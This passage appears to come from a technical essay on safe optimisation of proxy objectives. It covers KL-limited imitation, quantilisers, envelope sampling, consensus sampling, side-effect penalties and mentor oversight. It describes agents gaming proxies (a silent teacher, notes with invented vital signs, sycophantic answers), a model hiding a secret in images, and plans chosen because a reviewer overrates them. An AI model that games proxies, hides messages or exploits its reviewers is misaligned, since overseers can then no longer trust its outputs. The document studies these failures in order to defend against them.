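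For any program and any event E that has never happened, there is a longer program that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for actions with a high proxy utility. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until E, so earlier data cannot change that ratio. Once E happens, an agent can follow the longer program's behaviour for the rest of its life at a total KL divergence of at most about Δ bits.

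The theorem puts this as follows. For any target, v, below the highest achievable proxy utility, some policy exceeds v after E and has

KL(S‖D) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × D(history)), in bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, d is a constant for the search code, and D(history) is the probability that the imitator gave to everything so far. The bound doesn't mention how the person behaves, so it holds even if she would never do anything of the kind.

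A cap on the density ratio has the same weakness. If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million. A quantiliser over whole lifetimes with a q that small could then make the switch every time.

More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

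The theorem is a serious concern for loose limits but less of one for tight limits. A total limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and a search routine in any ordinary programming language is longer than that. But the limit has to cover the agent's whole life, and an allowance of just 0.01 nats per word would come to 10,000 nats over a million words. The danger also depends on whether near-maximal proxy utility is harmful and whether the agent is capable enough to achieve it. Finally, nobody can compute the ideal imitator, and real ones may behave differently.

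### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another model scored the positive sentiment of each reply from 0 to 1, and this score was the proxy. The agent started from Mixtral's own behaviour and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They enforced the budget as a hard limit because, with an ordinary penalty, the agent either found a strategy whose score far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing.

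With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Short exchanges left room for more of them, and the agent even switched from double to single spacing for the same reason. It used many of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

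A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always follow a behaviour only if the imitator gives that behaviour a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. Nobody counted, but their guess is plausible. When conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore watch the total KL as well as the KL per token.

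The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would not show, with little divergence from the base distribution. It does not test whether near-optimal strategies are usually simple. The harm in the experiment was a teacher's rudeness, which Cohen and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 it asks the person what to do. If the models disagree completely, it always asks.

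The set contains every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. If the true model of the person has prior weight w and α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ it stays in the set forever. As long as it does, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. A limit on KL from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the person, and it rules out any action the person would never take.

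The guarantee for quantilisers also applies here. If S never makes an action more than R times as likely as the imitator does, it never makes that action more than R times as likely as the person does. The expected hidden cost is then at most R times the person's mean hidden cost, provided that hidden costs are never negative and asking is harmless.

The method takes up the person's time. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare but need not stop. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The method also needs the true model to be among the candidates, the same realisability assumption that causes trouble for Bayesian corrections of the proxy. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million,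 which could leave a great many models in the set.

Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. They think a panel of models might be progress, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the panel covers every important possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

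### Side effects with no limit

Even accurate samples of human behaviour may not have a useful k. Taylor worried about "butterfly effects", in which an ordinary action has very large consequences far in the future, some good and some bad. These may nearly cancel under D but, as in the factory example, need not cancel under a quantiliser, so the quantiliser has no guarantee.

How much this matters depends on whether the side effects are related to the score. Suppose every option has a hidden cost of either 1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. If the sign is independent of U, a quantiliser's expected hidden cost is zero, and the missing guarantee does no harm. But if options in the top-scoring half of D have a positive hidden cost 51% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 has an expected hidden cost of 20. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with any confidence would take about 10,000 draws,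 and the effects might not appear for decades.

For example, a university that ranks research projects by their expected number of publications may favour predictable projects and lose the side projects that occasionally start new fields.

### Successors

Demski and Garrabrant also object that quantilising probably won't *tile*, meaning that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. The agent ranks plans by U, and a successor that maximises U will usually score higher than one that quantilises. Suppose one plan in 10,000 under D builds a maximiser, and all such plans score near the top. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then builds a maximiser up to 1% of the time, and one with q = 0.0001 could build one every time.

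The earlier reply from MIRI, that building a maximiser is rare under D, applies the bound soundly if k includes the harm that a successor would do. But people often write maximising programs, for jobs like planning delivery routes, and those programs have been harmless partly because they could do little else. An estimate of k based on past maximisers would therefore be low, but it wouldn't cover the different kind that a more capable agent would build.

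Successors that do quantilise can also cause trouble. If developers train each new system on the choices of the previous one and use the result as its D, the density ratios multiply. After three generations with q = 0.1, an option can be a thousand times as likely as it was under the original distribution. Keeping the original D for every generation would prevent this, but the developers would have to enforce it, because keeping D does not help the agent increase U.

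## Doing without a trusted base distribution

A decision-maker who can't find a base distribution D with a defensible k can still limit the harm from a proxy, using methods that don't require the same trust in D. Each method must rest on some other belief about the proxy's error, because without one the possible loss is unlimited under any rule. The important differences between the methods are what she has to believe and whether she can check it.

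### Limiting the loss

If no hidden harm can exceed B, the maximiser gets at least the highest score minus B. Carey's proof of this does not depend on D, so a decision-maker with a small enough B can select as strongly as she likes. Insurance or the ability to undo a decision can provide such a limit.

Suppose an insurer offers to cover any hidden loss beyond 0.2 on any of the hundred plans. The maximiser can then guarantee herself 0.8 minus the premium. The best guarantee from knowing that k is 0.1 was 0.558, so the policy is worth buying at any premium below 0.242. An insurer that priced it from the record of plans drawn from D would expect to pay out 0.098 per plan, so it might well charge less than 0.242. But the maximiser always takes the bad plan, so the insurer would pay 9.8 every time and would soon raise the price or refuse to cover the top plan. The arrangement lasts only if the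 insurer knows how she selects. It also limits only her own loss, so a plan that poisons a river would still harm others.

Being able to undo a decision can be more useful, because she also learns something from each attempt. Suppose she would see a plan's hidden loss soon after starting and could reverse the plan at a loss of 0.2. She tries the top plan, sees its hidden loss, reverses the plan and takes plan ninety-nine, which leaves her with 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. If every plan has a hidden loss of 0.1 instead, she keeps the top plan and gets 0.90.

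Machine learning relies heavily on this kind of trial and error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially try all possible behaviours. This approach fails if the harm appears only after it can no longer be reversed, or if reversing the decision restores only part of what changed, as when a backup restores deleted files but can't undo a leak.

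### Limiting the kind of cost

She could also restrict the form of the hidden cost instead of its size, as in the earlier suggestion to guard only against cost functions that a learning system could represent. That suggestion was meant to address two practical problems, that sampling is too slow when useful options are very rare and that nobody can train a system directly on the true utility. With learnable costs, gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, could train the system. The result would look much like *apprenticeship learning*, in which a system infers an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour.

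A simple class of costs shows how much such a restriction can achieve. Suppose the hidden cost is a weighted sum of measurable features,

c(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a),

where no weight or feature is negative and nobody knows the weights. If each feature of option a is at most R times its average under D, then

c(a) ≤ R × E_D[c] ≤ Rk.

She can therefore choose a single option with certainty, even one that D never produces, for which k alone does not limit the loss. For example, a delivery firm might believe that its hidden costs come only from hours driven and night deliveries, which each add costs in proportion to their amount. An untried plan with at most 1.5 times the usual amount of each then has a hidden cost of at most 1.5k.

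The method can fail if the restriction is wrong. If accidents rise steeply after ten hours of driving, the cost is not proportional to hours and the bound is wrong. With the hundred plans, suppose she believes the hidden cost is proportional to the score. If the mean cost is 0.1, the top plan's cost is then at most 0.198, so she takes it and expects at least 0.802. If the whole cost is on that plan, she gets −9. Past harms can show that a class is too small, but not that it is large enough for options nobody has tried. The method also still depends on D, because k sets the overall size of the costs.

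### Checking the options that selection will favour

Another approach is to measure the true utility of a few options and use the results to correct the proxy before selecting by it. The choice of which options to measure matters a great deal. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this for language models and proposes a method called *envelope sampling*.

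In their procedure, the developer first draws n outputs from a labelling distribution, L, and obtains the true utility of each. She uses these labels to turn U into a corrected proxy, r, and then trains the model on r, which ideally produces the exponential tilt of D by r. L is usually D itself, but samples from D rarely include the outputs that U badly overrates.

Write T_f for the tilt of D by a score f at strength b. Training on r gives T_r, while T_V is the tilt she would get from the true utility. Measuring quality by expected V minus the KL penalty, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

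shortfall of T_r compared with T_V ≤ (b/2) × C × Var_L(V − r).

The last factor is the variance, under L, of the error that remains after correction. C is the largest density ratio, relative to L, of any distribution tilted by a score between r and V. The proof shows that the shortfall equals b/2 times a weighted average of the variance of V − r under these tilted distributions, and each of these variances is at most C times the variance under L. The labels therefore help to the extent that L covers the outputs the final model might favour.

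She doesn't know V, so she needs an L that covers many possibilities at once. The envelope takes the highest probability that any candidate tilt gives each output, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. Suppose two candidate scores lead to tilts of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) over three outputs. The maxima are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 1.7, so no candidate gives any output more than 1.7 times its probability under the envelope. The envelope makes the worst such ratio as small as possible, whereas the ratio could reach 8 if she drew her labels from the first tilt alone.

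The candidates in the paper are all the scores that differ from U by an amount with a standard deviation of at most M under T_U and a range of at most S. The envelope depends only on each output's probability under T_U and gives extra weight to less likely outputs. With b = 4, M = 0.5 and S = 1, an output that T_U picks 90% of the time and one that it picks 1% of the time get labels in a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. In practice, the developer can draw outputs from the model trained on U and accept the less likely ones more readily. When every output has a tiny probability, as with long texts, the weights are nearly equal unless bS is very large, so the envelope is close to T_U.

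### Rare overrated outputs

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case with one good output, worth 0, and K bad ones, each worth −1. The proxy gives the good output its true score of 0 but gives each bad one a score of γ > 0. The bad outputs have a small total probability ε under D, so the proxy looks accurate on ordinary samples. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 1, the proxy overestimates utility by only 0.02 on average under D, but a tilt with b = 10 picks a bad output more than 99% of the time.

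Suppose that each label corrects only the output it belongs to. With K = 1,000 bad outputs and a 5% allowance for bad luck, their theorem gives these label counts:

| Labels drawn from | Result |
|---|---|
| D | about 187,000 labels are not enough |
| The envelope | about 19,800 labels are enough |
| Any distribution | about 1,870 labels are not enough |

"Not enough" means that, with 95% probability, at least twelve bad outputs remain uncorrected and the tilt still picks a bad output at least 73% of the time. Once every bad output has a label, the chance of picking a bad output falls below one in a million. The advantage over D grows in proportion to 1/ε as bad outputs become rarer. But the case is artificial, because a real correction usually carries over to similar outputs.

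The first of their two experiments used a correction that does carry over. A small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The score rewarded notes for recording vital signs, even ones the writing model had invented. A rating of how acceptable each note was, given by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for true utility. Another model then rewrote the scoring instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes. The table gives the results after the longest training.

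| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Corrected with notes from D | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Corrected with notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two corrected versions differ in quality by 0.095, well outside the margin of error. But the better version barely improved on the untrained model, so the benefit was mostly in avoiding harm. A language model rated the quality, and no physician reviewed the notes.

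In the second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and tilting by the uncorrected proxy raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels from D, but 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

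However, there were only 116 possible answers. Labelling them all took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from D, but a developer could have just listed them. It is fairer to compare the two at the same number of different answers labelled. With 58 labelled, the envelope still had a lower error rate, 19.4% against 36.9% for D.

Envelope sampling has an advantage over a quantiliser because it doesn't require D to be safe. But it starts from D, so it can't produce any output to which D gives zero probability. The guarantee assumes that both V and the corrected proxy lie near U, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically can't be verified. If U overrates some output by far more than S allows, the envelope may give that output too few labels. The labels must also reveal the harm, so the method wouldn't help with a loss that appears only once a plan is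 under way.

### Several models, some of them safe

A decision-maker may be fairly sure that most models in a group are safe without being able to vouch for any one of them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm with a safety guarantee based on that belief. The algorithm takes m models, at least s of which are assumed to be safe, and a limit of R attempts.

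1. It picks a model at random and draws an output from it.
2. It looks up the probability that each of the m models gives to that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all m.
4. If it rejects the output, it tries again. After R rejections it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models give an output probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, it has a 95% chance of acceptance. If a corrupted model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it one in a million, its chance of acceptance is about 6 in a million.

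The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, which can't exceed the average for the s safest models. Summing over the unsafe outputs and the R attempts gives the bound. Using the rule doesn't require knowing which models are safe or defining an unsafe output.

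This bound has the same form as the quantiliser's cap, with R in place of 1/q and the average of the safest models as the base distribution, although nobody can identify which models those are. Consensus sampling does not select by U, but a quantiliser could use its output distribution as D. If failures to answer count as harmless options, the hidden cost of this combination is at most R/q times the safest models' average.

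The algorithm can give no answer when the models rarely agree. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. Getting that bound below 5% takes 29 attempts, which raises the limit on risk to 29 times the safe models' average risk. Overlap can shrink exponentially with text length, even between harmless models, so the method suits short answers from a restricted set much better than essays.

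Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures that might contain a hidden message. Two sources drew pictures normally, and a third encoded a fictitious credit card number in each picture without visibly changing it. Choosing a source at random would select the third source a third of the time. Across thirty prompts, consensus sampling returned none of the third source's pictures, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. Thirty trials are still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 12%. More importantly, the two normal sources were the same model, so the experiment did not test whether separately trained models overlap enough.

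The bound is of little use if the models share a fault. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts that defeat one model's safety training also defeat many others, and the panels of reward models described earlier shared many errors. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), adds a record of how often the algorithm accepts outputs and a step that excludes models that look unsafe. It still assumes that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

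### Penalties for side effects

A designer may find it easier to name one harmless action, such as doing nothing, than a whole distribution of fairly safe ones. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve compared with such a default. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which may be arbitrary. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a, and let a₀ be the default. The agent maximises

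U(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(a₀).

The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably has a large effect on what people care about too. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of three goals after doing nothing. A careful action with a proxy score of 5 changes these scores to 10, 9 and 10, while a reckless one with a proxy score of 8 changes them to 4, 16 and 2. The changes total 1 for the careful action and 20 for the reckless one. With λ = 6, the careful action scores 4.8 after the penalty and the reckless one 4.0. With λ = 3, they score 4.9 and 6.0, so the agent chooses the reckless one. Increases count as well as decreases, which discourages the agent from gaining power it does not need.

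The choice of default can create odd incentives. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares three defaults. Measuring from the starting state penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a clock's hands moving. Measuring from a world where the agent never acted can lead it to rescue a vase, collect the reward, and then destroy the vase to cancel the side effect. The third default avoids these problems by making a new comparison at each step between acting and not acting. In tests in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), this version removed the incentive to cancel good effects. Penalising increases as well as decreases can still hinder desirable change, according to the same paper.

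Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulations, which surprised them. The basic method has no guarantee about the rate of harm, however, and no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems. They replace the Qᵢ with any set of scores from overseers and drop the scaling. After each decision they adjust λ by

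new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the user will accept, and η is a step size. A harmful decision raises λ, and a harmless one lowers it slightly. Above some level, λ*, the penalty is always large enough to make the agent choose the default, which they assume causes no loss. So λ can never climb far above λ*, and this limits the total loss. Starting from λ₀, the average loss over t decisions is at most

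α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/t.

If α is 0.05, λ* − λ₀ is 3 and η is 0.1, the average loss over a thousand decisions is at most 0.081. The bound needs no assumption about how situations arise, but someone has to observe the losses. It also permits a loss of 1 at the first decision, so it suits frequent, moderate harms. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

Doing nothing can cause harm, and the auxiliary scores may miss harmful actions, such as insulting a customer, that barely change what the agent could do next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses data from a safe reference policy to calibrate how far a new policy may depart from it. This requires a trusted way of acting, which the methods in this section try to do without.

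### Aiming for a stated level

Much of the trouble with proxies comes from pushing the score as high as possible, so one remedy is to ask for a particular result instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) gives the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several measures, such as buying ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. An aspiration can set an upper limit as well as a lower one, whereas a satisficer may still take the highest score available.

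With a single measure, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. It chooses one action by any criterion, then randomizes between it and a second action whose expected total is on the other side of the target. For example, if the target is 5 and the two actions have expected totals of 6 and 2, it takes the first with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. It then sets a new target for each situation that might follow. Dima and colleagues prove that this method meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no situation recurs.

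The guarantee covers only measures the agent can compute, so it does not limit hidden costs. Suppose the target for the hundred plans is an average score of 0.75. The agent could toss a coin between the top plan and plan fifty, or it could draw evenly from the top 51 plans. Both meet the target exactly. If the top plan has a hidden loss of 10, the expected true utility is −4.25 for the coin toss and 0.554 for the even draw.

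Any protection therefore comes from how the agent chooses among the actions that meet its target. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, such as avoiding situations from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They also suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This assumes that harmful ways of meeting the target are rare, which is a belief about a base distribution. Another criterion is to stay close to a default policy learned from people, which is also a base distribution.

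A modest target still has some value, because an agent can make a hundred paperclips in many harmless ways, whereas any way of making a trillion would interfere with what other people want.

### Asking a person

A system can also act alone in familiar cases and ask a trusted person about the rest, where the proxy is least reliable. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Its payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to keep the product of these chances high. This is demanding because a 99.9% chance of safety in each round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds.

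Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They get a better result when the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent then does almost as well as the mentor, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explains that the agent's *total* shortfall must shrink towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. An ordinary learning guarantee, in which only the average shortfall shrinks, would still allow a catastrophe.

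The method requires a safe, available mentor and a way to tell which cases are unfamiliar. Nothing about the top plan of the hundred looks unusual, so the decision-maker might instead send every plan above some score to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer passes all sound plans, and the decision-maker takes plan ninety-nine whenever the reviewer rejects the top one. The reviewer has to catch the hidden loss about 96% of the time for this to match the quantiliser's guarantee of 0.558. If the reviewer catches it 80% of the time, the expected result is −1.01.

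Review also becomes less reliable if the system searches for plans that the reviewer will approve. If a reviewer has a 4% chance of approving each harmful plan, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one of fifty is 87%. The reviewer's approval becomes another proxy, and selection favours the plans that the reviewer overrates.

### Which assumptions are easier to check

All seven methods replace the trusted distribution with another assumption, but in several of them the new assumption closely resembles the old one. Consensus sampling caps the density ratio relative to the average of the safe models. A harmless default is a D with all its probability on one action, and a mentor is a source of trusted choices that the agent can consult when needed. A restricted class of costs still needs k. Only two methods, a limit on the loss and a stated target, do not need D, and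 the target gives no guarantee about true utility.

A limit on the loss seems the easiest assumption to check, because she can read a contract or rehearse a reversal before anything depends on it. A harmless default seems the next easiest, at least for narrow tasks with a long record of the system being switched off. She can test a mentor with planted cases, although these may be easier than real ones. With consensus sampling, she can observe how often the models agree but not how many of them are safe. The hardest assumptions to check are that the costs belong to a restricted class and that V is close to U, because both concern options that nobody has evaluated.

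| Method | What it trusts | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the loss | A contract, or a way to undo the decision | At least the highest score minus B | The harm falls outside the cover or appears too late |
| Restricted class of costs | The class includes the real cost, and k is right | A hidden cost of at most Rk, for weighted sums of features | The harm depends on something outside the class |
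| Envelope sampling | V and the corrected proxy lie near U | A shortfall of at most (b/2) × C × the variance of the remaining error | The proxy is further off than assumed, or the labels miss the harm |
| Consensus sampling | At least s of the models are safe | At most R times the average risk of the s safest | The models share a fault, or agree too rarely to give an answer |
| Side-effect penalty | A harmless default, and scores that respond to harm | With calibration, an average loss that settles at α or below | Inaction does harm, or one early loss is catastrophic |
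| Stated target | A correct model of the world | An expected score within the target | The agent meets the target in a harmful way |
| Asking a person | A safe mentor whose decisions the agent can learn | Nearly the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe | The agent does not recognise a dangerous case, or the mentor misses the harm |
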